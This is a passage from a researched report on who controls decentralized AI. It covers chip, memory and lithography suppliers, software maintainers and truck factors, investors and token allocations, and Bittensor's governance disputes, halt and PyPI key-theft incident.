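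Every machine in the scan runs Ollama because the researchers searched for nothing else. Software is therefore the scan's most concentrated layer, but the scan couldn't measure how concentrated software is in general. A wider search would certainly find more variety in software, and the most popular models and formats may differ on other programs.

The scan also missed every Ollama user who kept the default setting and companies that run models behind a firewall. People who expose a machine may do so carelessly, or to reach it from elsewhere or share it, and they could prefer different models from private users. The 48% therefore describes only exposed Ollama machines and cannot be converted into a share of all open-weight models in use. It is still useful as independent evidence, because download counts and the scan have very different biases and both show that most people choose from a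 small number of model families.

### Networks that answer requests together

Owners of exposed Ollama machines don't coordinate with one another, whereas decentralized inference services such as Petals, or Chutes on Bittensor, assign customers' requests to different owners' machines. The number of machines is a poor measure of control, as the number of nodes is for Bitcoin, because a few machines might answer nearly all the requests. A better measure is each operator's share of the requests, counting machines with the same owner together.

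Even that share can mislead when a network splits the model, as Petals does. The owners who together hold every copy of one part can stop the whole model by leaving, as with the stages of Pluralis-8B. The number of owners needed to stop the service is therefore the size of the smallest such group.

Open weights make this kind of failure easier to repair during inference than during training. If the weights are on Hugging Face, the owners who left can interrupt the service but can't keep it offline, because someone else can download the missing part and the service can resume, perhaps within an hour.

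Who runs the directory that tells customers which machines to contact needs to be checked separately. If one company runs it, that company can leave out an operator or refuse a customer, even if no operator answers more than 1% of the requests. A refused customer whose own computer is too small to run the model would have to find another host.

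## Supply-chain records: chips, software maintainers and funding

Volunteers in a training run depend on other parties even if they own their graphics cards. Only a few companies can make the cards, the cards need their maker's software, and an investor may pay the developers who wrote the training program. Ledgers and internet scans don't record these dependencies, so the evidence comes from market surveys, annual reports, code repositories and funding announcements. This evidence is good for chips but much less complete for funding.

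### Who makes the chips

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip, and a foundry manufactures it using lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Other manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and deliver the model's weights fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML states in its 2025 annual report that it is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines. It shipped the first one meant for high-volume production in 2018. Sirois (2026) reports in *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* that the machines are sold out through 2028, so a foundry that wants extra ones will probably wait until 2029 even if ASML is willing to sell.

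Taiwan's TSMC earned 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares include simple chips for televisions and cars, so they understate TSMC's lead in AI. TSMC earned 77% of its wafer revenue, very roughly $30 billion, from its more advanced processes. Samsung's foundry and SMIC together earned less than a quarter of that from all their chips. TSMC's share of advanced contract manufacturing is therefore probably above 80%.

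Memory is a little less concentrated. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64%.

Chip design looks more open, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. But The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports that the newest chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to the same TSMC process in 2026. A customer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's would therefore still depend on TSMC.

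| Resource | Largest holders | Parties needed for a majority | HHI (equal holders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 1 | 1 (1) |
| Contract chipmaking, all kinds | TSMC, 72.5% | 1 | 0.53 (1.9) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 50%; Samsung, 33% | 1 or 2 | 0.39 (2.6) |
| AI chip design, by computing capacity | Nvidia, over 60% | 1 | At least 0.36 (at most 2.8) |

The majority column is less informative for chips than for a blockchain, because nobody votes on chips. A buyer wants to know how much of the supply would disappear if one company stopped selling. That would be about half for memory and all of it for EUV machines. Every advanced chip has to pass through each of these steps, so a second designer or a third memory maker can't make up for a missing lithography machine.

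### Who owns the computing capacity

Five companies own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even if the five had equal shares, four would hold 57%, so the Nakamoto coefficient is at most 4. Google has the most capacity, mainly because of its own TPU chips.

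The estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is approximate. It converts every chip to a number of Nvidia H100s by peak speed, and it assigns ownership informally because outside investors own part of some data centres. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, and it covers only data-centre chips, not gaming cards, which many volunteers use. But gaming cards don't offer much independence from Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, which counts the chips mentioned in research papers, found 6,557 citations for one Nvidia gaming card, the RTX 4090, and 264 for Groq, the most-cited startup chip. It also reports that Nvidia has since bought Groq.

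The company that owns a chip is not always the one that uses it. OpenAI rents most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, although it planned to buy many TPUs of its own in 2026. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use much of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content.

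The party to count when measuring effective control of a rented server is its owner, because the owner can stop the machine or refuse to renew the contract, whatever the customer is running. This also applies to a decentralized run whose contributors rent their hardware. If fifty contributors rent from the same cloud company, that company counts as one party controlling all of their machines.

### What a supplier can do after the sale

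A supplier's main power is to refuse the next sale. Governments also use this power, sometimes against each other. For example, Chinese technology companies that obey both American and Chinese rules have almost nowhere to use an Nvidia H200. Tom's Hardware reports that American rules require H200s ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

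Chips that people already have are much harder to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. American export controls depend on checking where a chip ends up and who uses it after the sale, but they provide no way to do so. H100s already contain counters for arithmetic operations, memory access and power use, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and anyone who can alter the firmware may be able to interfere with them.

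One proposal would have a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. The extra circuits would need little space, since 10,000 security blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. The cards already in volunteers' computers would never have the extra circuits.

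A chipmaker could more realistically exert control through drivers, the programs a computer uses to operate its graphics card. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, whose driver and firmware roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. A few weeks later Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. A chipmaker can therefore slow down one kind of calculation, at least on a card it designed with this in mind. Slowing AI training this way would be less precise, because a volunteer's training run and a student's homework use much the same arithmetic.

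Nvidia can also change its licences. At the end of 2017 it barred most data-centre use of its gaming-card drivers, with an exception for blockchain work. A hosting company with a room of cheap gaming cards couldn't legally use the new drivers to run AI on them, but individuals at home were unaffected.

A chip maker can also exert control by ending support for old hardware. Version 13 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs, was released in 2025 and dropped support for three older generations of chips. Owners of those chips can keep using version 12, but new training programs will need features it lacks, so the chips will gradually drop out of new runs even though no one has disabled them.

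### How far Chinese chips are a substitute

If Nvidia refused to sell, Huawei would be the obvious alternative supplier. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports market shares for data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of the year, using figures from the market research firm IDC. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) adds that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Alibaba's chip division had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. These six shares give an HHI of about 0.20, equivalent to roughly five equal holders. By that measure, China's AI chip market is the least concentrated for which figures are available.

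Sources disagree about Nvidia's share in China. IDC puts it at 34% but didn't say which products that includes. Tom's Hardware puts it at zero and quotes Nvidia's annual filing, in which the company says it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. The two figures may cover different chips or different periods, but no public information resolves the difference.

IDC's figures also count weak and strong chips equally, although the manufacturing processes available to Huawei are several years behind TSMC's best. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory widens from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 gaps gives Nvidia a 99-fold lead in total computing power. Smuggling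 wouldn't close this gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would have 11 times as much memory as before but still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to get around its manufacturing limits, but the first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

The Council on Foreign Relations similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. The Council is arguing for export controls, so it has a reason to stress how far behind China is, but Epoch AI's figures support the same conclusion.

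Lithography is further off still. Chinese companies are working on machines that use deep ultraviolet light, an older technology than EUV. According to *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), these machines don't endanger ASML's position, and a decision in Washington is more likely to hurt the company.

Software is the other obstacle. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with CUDA. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports the same pattern in the market. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that these chips already run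 popular models and are starting to train new ones. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. If that is right, large-scale training on Chinese hardware is already possible, even if it takes more time and engineering.

Decentralized training might be a good way to use mixed hardware. Sites using DiLoCo exchange only changes to the weights, so one site could use Huawei chips and another Nvidia chips. Checking the work would be difficult because different chips round numbers differently, and honest participants' results on Psyche already vary enough to make strict checks impractical.

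Chinese chips are a possible second source for inference for groups outside China, but a poor one for training. Inside China they are a real alternative to Nvidia, but a lab that switches comes to depend on Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese government instead of on the US government's permission.

### Who can change the code

Most AI software is open source, meaning that anyone may copy the code and alter their copy. To change the official version, a developer proposes a change, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it, which means adding it to the official code. Someone, who may not be the person who merged the change, then publishes a release, the packaged version that most people install.

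A common measure of a project's dependence on individuals is its truck factor: how few developers could leave (or, in the original joke, be hit by a truck) before most of the code lacks anyone who knows it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from the history of changes. For every file they score how well each developer knows it:

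knowledge = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number that other people have made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file. If the creator of a file has made 10 changes and a colleague has made five, the creator scores 5.46 and the colleague 3.34. The colleague's score is 61% of the creator's, so only the creator counts as an author.

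The method then removes developers one at a time, starting with the author of the most files, until more than half of the files have no author left. For example, in a program with 1,000 files, Ana might be the only author of 400, Ben of 250 and Chen of 150, with Ana and Ben both authors of the other 200. If Ana leaves, 400 files have no author. If Ben leaves too, 850 have none, so the truck factor is 2. Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of 2 or less in 65% of the 133 popular projects they examined.

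Suppose the project also has Dana, who has never written any of the code but holds the password to the account that publishes releases. The truck factor would be the same with or without her. Yet she could send an altered version to every user, while Ana, who wrote most of the code, might have to ask Dana to publish a correction. The truck factor measures how badly losing people would hurt a project. Neither it nor the counts of programmers' changes that Ju and colleagues used for blockchains measures what people can do while they are there.

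The next table covers five pieces of software as of early 2026. PyTorch is the standard toolkit for building and training models. vLLM serves models to many users at once, and llama.cpp runs them on personal computers.

| Software | Owner | Who can merge and release | Where maintainers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation | Maintainers, with a small core group to settle disputes | Largely Meta; some at Nvidia and elsewhere |
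| vLLM | PyTorch Foundation | Its committers | Berkeley, Red Hat, the startup Inferact and others |
| llama.cpp | Open licence; led by its creator, Georgi Gerganov | Gerganov and other maintainers | Hugging Face employs the core team |
| BlockTrain | Spheroid Labs | Not stated | Spheroid Labs |

CUDA is the only one of the first four that users can't legally copy and keep developing. Its licence also restricts translating its output to run on other companies' chips. PyTorch eases the problem somewhat because it also runs on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A developer who uses only PyTorch's own functions therefore has less code to rewrite when changing hardware.

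A company can have everyday influence over software it doesn't formally own, as Meta does with PyTorch. Meta created PyTorch and handed it to the foundation in 2022. The foundation's member companies pay for events and testing machines, but they don't vote on the code, and maintainers hold their positions as individuals. Meta therefore can't order a change, but it could give its engineers other work. The foundation would still own the name and the code, but fewer people would have time to maintain it.

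llama.cpp has moved in the opposite direction. Gerganov started it on his own in 2023, and his small company joined Hugging Face in February 2026. He and his team said they would keep technical control. Much of the software for running models at home, including Ollama in its earlier versions, has relied on llama.cpp or its underlying library, so one company now pays key people behind a good part of that software. This is mostly influence. The licence is permissive, and if Hugging Face tried to spoil the program, others could continue from an old copy the same day, although they would have to do without the people who know it best.

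BlockTrain depends on a method published by an outside company, Sakana. Its first version only approximated the method, and its average error on text was 3.243. Spheroid Labs then inspected Sakana's public code and copied its exact mechanics. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* reports that this change, together with different settings and larger blocks, reduced the error to 1.359, close to the 1.32 of a conventionally trained model. Sakana can't withdraw the method, but without its code BlockTrain's error might still be near 3.243. The tests also used Nvidia's A100 and GH200 chips.

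### A false package at Christmas

In December 2022 an attacker delivered malicious code to users of PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions that the project publishes every day, without changing PyTorch itself. The builds needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. When the installer found the name in both places, it installed the copy from PyPI.

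From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly build on Linux this way got the attacker's package. It collected system details, the list of user accounts, the keys people use to log in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside address. PyTorch's maintainers told users to uninstall it, renamed the component and reserved the old name on PyPI. The stable releases that most people use were unaffected.

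The attacker had never contributed to PyTorch and had no right to merge code, but controlling one package name on PyPI was enough to keep the attack going for five days. A training run in which every participant installs the same packages is exposed to the same kind of attack, however many people own the machines.

### Hugging Face as a host

Hugging Face, the source of the download figures cited earlier, is also a supplier. Psyche's participants upload their checkpoints there, Pluralis asks contributors to log in with a Hugging Face account, and many programs automatically fetch a model from the site when given its name. The company can delete a model, require people to identify themselves before downloading it, or limit how quickly they can download, but it has no control over copies already on other people's disks.

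Replacing Hugging Face as the host of a single model takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to upload at a gigabit per second. Someone then has to publish the new address and a fingerprint of the file, so users can check that nobody has tampered with it. On a larger scale, users in mainland China have had no direct access to Hugging Face since 2023, and they manage with ModelScope and mirror sites.

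Replacing all of Hugging Face would be much slower. The site holds millions of models, many of which are stored nowhere else. Its records of which models were built from which others, its user reviews and its download counts would be even harder to reproduce. A project can protect itself cheaply if it stores its own copies elsewhere in advance.

The developers of PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp work on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so one of the five largest owners of AI chips also hosts the code. A full copy of a project includes its history, and any developer who has downloaded one could publish it elsewhere within hours. Discussions, permissions and automated tests would take longer to rebuild.

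### Investors and token treasuries

Kryś and colleagues counted $145 million of venture capital by mid-2025, relying on company announcements and press reports for most of that total. Gensyn is a London company building a network on which people pay for machine-learning work.

| Project | Main investments announced by mid-2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | $5.5 million led by Distributed Global and CoinFund; $15 million led by Founders Fund | None issued by then |
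| Nous Research | $5.2 million led by Distributed Global and OSS Capital; $50 million led by Paradigm | Paradigm's round valued all future tokens at $1 billion |
| Gensyn | $6.5 million led by Eden Block; $43 million led by a16z crypto | Plan: 40.4% to a community treasury, 29.6% to investors, 25% to the team, 5% to others |
| Pluralis | $7.6 million led by Union Square Ventures and CoinFund | None issued by then |
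| Bittensor | No sale to investors at launch | Capped at 21 million, paid out for work on the network |

CoinFund backed three of the five, including Gensyn, where it took part in both rounds, and Distributed Global backed two. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, invested in Prime Intellect personally. Projects that look like independent competitors may therefore get advice and introductions from the same few people. These links fall well short of common control, because a fund that owns a small part of three companies can't make them act together. It would also usually rather see them compete and one of them become very valuable.

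An investor's control over a company depends on the rights it received for its money. A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so an investor who appoints three of five directors controls the company. An investor who appoints only one can influence decisions and may have a contractual veto over selling the business or issuing new shares. Funding announcements seldom mention these terms and the contracts are private, so a list of investors shows only who might have control.

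Tokens are easier to analyse, at least in theory. Gensyn's plan gives investors and the team 54.6% of the tokens, a majority if every token has a vote. If the treasury's 40.4% doesn't vote, investors and the team have 92% of the votes. But someone who can direct the treasury's tokens needs less than another 10% to win. Control therefore depends partly on who signs for the treasury, which the name "community treasury" doesn't show. At Nous, $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion would buy about 5% of the future tokens, too few to decide a vote unless hardly anyone else took part.

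Outsiders had to buy or earn Bittensor's token, TAO, so investors received no large founding allocation. Digital Currency Group, an investment company, still accumulated TAO and founded Yuma, which runs a validator. Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, so money directly buys influence over which work earns a reward. The Opentensor Foundation, which launched the network, has also run a large validator.

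Funders also have power because they can stop paying, as orbit@home's did. They have more of it when a project needs new money often. If Prime Intellect spent $1 million a month (an invented figure), a $15 million investment would last 15 months. An investor who disliked one of its models could refuse to join the next round, but the company would already have the money for the current run. A project that needs a new grant every quarter is under more pressure to do what its funder wants.

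### How long each would take to replace

The harm from losing a supplier depends on two periods: S, how long a project could carry on without it, and R, how long the project would need to find another. The interruption lasts

max(0, R − S)

If the server that merges everyone's updates disappears, S is zero, so a run that needs a week to set up another server loses a week. If a project has enough money for 15 months (S) and needs six months to find a new investor (R), losing its current investor causes no interruption. If Nvidia stopped selling chips, S would be several years because existing cards would keep working. R might be longer than that, and the project couldn't grow in the meantime. Dependence on chips therefore limits the growth of decentralized AI more than it endangers current work.

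The Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI and reached a compatible result in October 2026. It found that chipmaking and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist everywhere else. Switching to an alternative still takes time, and how long depends on how a project is built. Pluralis kept the checkpoints and the first and last stages of its model on its own machines, so its contributors would have more to rebuild than contributors to INTELLECT-1, who could start from published code and weights. Bittensor's users would have to agree on which new ledger to recognise.

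The periods below are rough estimates of R, assuming the supplier leaves without warning, everyone else cooperates, and copies of the code and recent weights survive.

| Project | Nvidia as a source of new training chips | Coordinator or ledger | Hugging Face as model host | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Years | Days to weeks | Hours to days | Months |
| Nous Research | Years | Weeks | Hours to days | Months |
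| Gensyn | Years | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Months |
| Pluralis | Years | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Months |
| Bittensor | Years, for subnets that train models | Months | Hours to days | No single funder; new tokens pay participants while buyers value them |

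## Incidents that showed who could act

Those replacement times are guesses about events that mostly haven't happened. Shares are similarly limited because they only show what someone could do. A company might hold 45% of a network's stake for years without anyone learning whether it would cut off a rival. Doing so once would show that it is both able and willing.

Incidents also have weaknesses as evidence. They are few, and the people involved usually disagree about what happened, often with money at stake. The most serious problem is that incidents reveal only powers that someone has used. If everyone knows that a founder can cut off their income, they may do what he wants without an incident ever occurring. A network with no incidents could therefore still be under central control.

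### Three keys and a senate

Bittensor has had two revealing incidents, and both involved the Opentensor Foundation, which launched the network, or its co-founder Jacob Steeves. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three Foundation keys control sudo, the mechanism for changing the ledger's software. Any two of the three keyholders, known as the triumvirate, can approve a change. In April 2026 Bittensor described them as trusted developers whom the Foundation had appointed early in the network's history. If they take their lead from the Foundation, one party effectively controls all three keys.

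Large validators once had a formal check on the triumvirate. Bittensor's *Senate* (2025) describes a body of up to twelve validators, each backed by more than 2% of the network's stake. According to Bittensor, an attacker under the original design would have needed both to compromise a triumvirate member and to control a majority of the senate's seats to pass a proposal. Votes were counted by seat rather than by stake, so seven senators who together held about 14% of the stake could have outvoted five much larger ones.

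Bittensor has since removed the senate from its software, and by mid-2026 it had no on-chain voting. The large stakers could still decide what miners earned, but they had no vote on the network's rules.

Steeves had acknowledged the problem before anyone left over it. He stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive in February 2026. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports his view that Bittensor couldn't be called unstoppable while a small group controlled the chain. The Foundation was still paying for infrastructure and running key nodes.

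### Covenant AI leaves

On 9 April 2026 Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, announced that his company was leaving Bittensor. It ran three subnets, Templar, Basilica and Grail, and had trained Covenant-72B, the network's best-known model. Dare wrote that the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "is a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) lists what he accused Steeves of doing:

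- suspending emissions, the newly issued tokens, to Covenant's subnets
- taking away the team's power to moderate its own community channels
- deprecating its subnet infrastructure, or withdrawing support for it, without anyone's agreement
- selling large amounts of tokens, visibly and at moments of conflict, to put economic pressure on the company

Dare also claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the triumvirate and deployed changes whenever he chose.

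Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because, he said, the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for miners. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, but said he later restored that ability and never removed Dare as moderator. He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure referred to. He didn't answer the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

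TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and was around $262 the next morning. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* puts the low near $253, a drop of about a quarter that erased close to $900 million of market value. Templar's token lost almost 63% in a day. The fall shows that traders thought the departure mattered, but it doesn't show whose account they believed. Covenant-72B had helped set off a 90% rise in TAO the month before, so even a friendly departure would probably have hurt the price.

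Steeves couldn't stop Covenant from taking its staff and its published model when it left. But Covenant couldn't take the subnets' future income, and people who had bought the subnets' tokens were left with the losses. One community member accused Dare of selling 37,000 TAO worth of those tokens as he left. The Defiant noted that nobody had independently verified this and that Dare hadn't publicly addressed it. Two weeks later, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) repeated the figure as fact.

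### Who was right about emissions

Dare's and Steeves's accounts could both be true. In April 2026, Bittensor was still dividing new tokens among subnets according to their net inflow of TAO. Selling a subnet's tokens takes TAO out of its pool, so it reduced the inflow used to set that subnet's share. Steeves is right that any holder can do this, but the effect depends on how much the holder can sell. If a subnet would otherwise have had a net inflow of 1,000 TAO, a sale worth 600 TAO cuts that by 60%, while a sale worth 6 TAO cuts it by 0.6%. An early investor with large holdings may therefore be able to greatly reduce a subnet's share of new tokens without any special privilege.

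Steeves could also be right that he can't suspend emissions alone, if doing so takes a second keyholder's signature. How much protection that gives depends on whether the second keyholder ever refuses. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new site called Tao Papers published what it described as internal documents and ledger analysis from whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site's central claim is that 38 of the network's 41 upgrades from 2023 to 2026 were proposed, first signed and deployed from computers that Steeves controlled, and that the other two keyholders signed within minutes. If so, Steeves effectively decided those upgrades himself, even though each needed a second signature.

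The ledger could confirm part of this because it records which addresses signed an upgrade and when. It doesn't show who was using each address or whether the keyholders had debated the upgrade privately beforehand. A second signature after three minutes could mean that the signer approved the upgrade without reviewing it, or that three keyholders had reviewed it carefully and agreed on a release time. It would be more informative to know whether any keyholder had ever refused to sign something Steeves wanted.

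| Claim | Status | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Foundation keys control upgrades | Documented by Bittensor | Already settled |
| Steeves sold tokens in Covenant's subnets | Documented; he admits it | Already settled |
| He timed the sales to apply pressure | Disputed | Ledger dates and sizes of his sales, set against the dates of the arguments; his motive would remain uncertain |
| He suspended emissions | Disputed | Each subnet's emissions by block, and any sudo calls, in March and April 2026 |
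| He restricted Dare's moderation | Partly documented; he admits a temporary restriction | Discord's logs; the ledger has no record of it |
| He deprecated Covenant's infrastructure | Unverifiable as stated | Dare would have to identify the infrastructure |
| He controls the triumvirate | Unverifiable from public records; he didn't respond | Signing order and times would help; private messages would help more |
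| Dare sold 37,000 TAO worth of tokens | Unverified | Ledger sales, if someone can show which addresses were his |

Several of these checks need only public data and a reliable list of who owns which address. The list is harder to get than the data, as it was for the AntPool group.

### What had changed by late 2026

Bittensor began redesigning its governance before the dispute. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes a three-phase plan from February: run a new system alongside sudo, add elections for the triumvirate's seats, then hold a vote to disable sudo. Dare's later departure may have added urgency.

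Control of the code also moved on 2 April, when the Foundation transferred nine repositories, including Bittensor's main programming toolkit and command-line program, to a new organisation called Latent 11. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, objects that this moved the concentration of control without reducing it, because no second team writes an alternative. The arrangement may not have lasted. By July, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, developers were working on the chain, toolkit and command-line program together, and by late August upgrades were coming from a GitHub account named RaoFoundation.

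A week after Dare's announcement, Steeves proposed a new way to decide who owns a subnet. A challenger locks up some of the subnet's tokens for months or years and receives a "conviction" score that shrinks as the lock runs down. For L tokens locked for a period T, the score after time t is

conviction = L × (1 − t/T)

Someone who locks 12,000 tokens for a year would have a score of 9,000 after three months. Every 30 days, ownership would go to whoever had the highest moving average. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reports that the plan in May was to allow takeovers at 10% conviction in subnets more than a year old. Bittensor released conviction-based ownership in July and in August set the threshold at 18% for a single account.

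This helps token holders whose subnet owner walks away, as Covenant did, but it does much less for an owner in conflict with the keyholders. Under the May plan, the keyholders had to approve a separate sudo transaction before any takeover.

Upgrades became easier to inspect. A release in late August needed two approvals, one from an automated build system and one from the triumvirate, according to NewReleases' *github RaoFoundation/subtensor v452*. Anyone could rebuild the software from the published code and compare it with the proposed upgrade byte by byte. That makes it hard to hide a change, but people who object to one still can't vote against it.

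Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a planned two-stage voting system that would give some large stakers and subnet owners limited power to block changes. In the first stage, a group of up to 20 selected proposers submits changes to the triumvirate, and two of its three members must approve each one within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers, half of them large stakers and half owners of leading subnets, then have a day or two to object. If 51% vote no, the change is cancelled. Otherwise it takes effect automatically, even if nobody votes.

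The plan would add a useful check, but the smallest group able to block a proposal would still be two members of the triumvirate, who could do it by ignoring the proposal for a week. With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object in time to stop a change. The reviewers also couldn't pass anything the triumvirate rejects.

Steeves had promised the new system for the summer of 2026. One draft of Bittensor's documentation said it had gone live on 24 June, but the *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, says it had not. None of the upgrades Bittensor listed through October introduced it. As far as these records show, the triumvirate still had the power Dare had complained about seven months earlier.

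### Thirty-five minutes to stop a blockchain

Bittensor kept running during the dispute, but this shows only that nobody stopped it that week. The Foundation had already stopped it once, in July 2024. *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (Cutler, 2026) reports that Astrid, a company with a financial interest in Bittensor, nevertheless said the network's survival showed that no single participant could disrupt it.

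The incident began on 22 May 2024, when someone used leaked credentials to upload an altered version of Bittensor's toolkit to PyPI, shortly before the genuine release with the same version number. A similar false package had reached PyTorch's users. The changes to Bittensor's toolkit affected a single file. According to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a company that builds on the network, the program sent a user's keys to an address almost identical to the Foundation's whenever the user unlocked a wallet.

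The thief waited about six weeks before emptying any wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the Foundation's timeline for 2 July, in UTC. The thefts began at 7:06 p.m., and the Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the network's validators behind a firewall so that no other computer could connect to the chain, which stopped all transactions. By then the thief had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

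The Foundation could do this because it controls the proof-of-authority system that runs Bittensor's ledger, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that this system is separate from the scoring of AI work, so someone with most of the stake in every subnet couldn't have kept the chain running.

The halt probably prevented further thefts, but it also froze the funds of everyone who had done nothing wrong. Validators couldn't submit new scores for miners' work either. ChainCatcher (2024) reported that the chain was still stopped about 35 hours after the last transaction, and that on 5 July the Foundation was still working to restore normal operation. TAO continued to trade on exchanges, but people who held their own tokens couldn't move them. Ordinary users couldn't overrule the Foundation, just as SETI@home's volunteers couldn't overrule Berkeley.

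Manifold and the operators of a bridge, a service that converts TAO for use on Ethereum, had shut the bridge ten minutes earlier, at 7:31. The thief had already moved 3,000 TAO through it and, not realising it had closed, sent in another 10,000, which stayed trapped. So the operators of one small service caught nearly a third of the stolen tokens without stopping anyone else's transactions on the chain.

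### An outage and an order

A company can also disable a decentralized service by accident. Infura runs Ethereum nodes for other companies' applications. On 11 November 2020, its nodes stopped following the ledger for several hours because they were running an old version of the most popular Ethereum node software. The developers had fixed a bug in newer versions without announcing it, and when a transaction triggered the bug, the old and new versions produced different ledgers.

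Ethereum itself kept running, since most miners had the newer software. But MetaMask, a widely used wallet, got its data from Infura by default, so many people saw wrong balances or couldn't send transactions. Binance and some other exchanges paused withdrawals. Users could get MetaMask working again by entering another node's address in the settings. This takes a few minutes for someone who knows that Infura is the problem, but many users had probably never heard of Infura.

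A conventional AI service is a useful comparison because its owner can shut it down. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its newest models after an order from the US government. Anthropic hadn't published the models' weights, so it had all four kinds of control over them, and the government needed to reach only one company. Customers could switch to another developer's model, but nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of the suspended ones. If the weights had been public, the same order could have stopped Anthropic's own service and its future releases, but not the copies on other people's machines.

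### What the figures would have predicted

| Incident | Layer | Who acted | Parties needed | Users' alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant dispute, 2026 | Funding, with governance in dispute | Steeves, by selling tokens; the rest is contested | 1 large holder to sell; 2 keyholders to change the rules | Leave with the published model, but lose the subnet's income |
| Bittensor halt, 2024 | Coordination of the ledger | Opentensor Foundation | 1 | None on the chain until it reopened |
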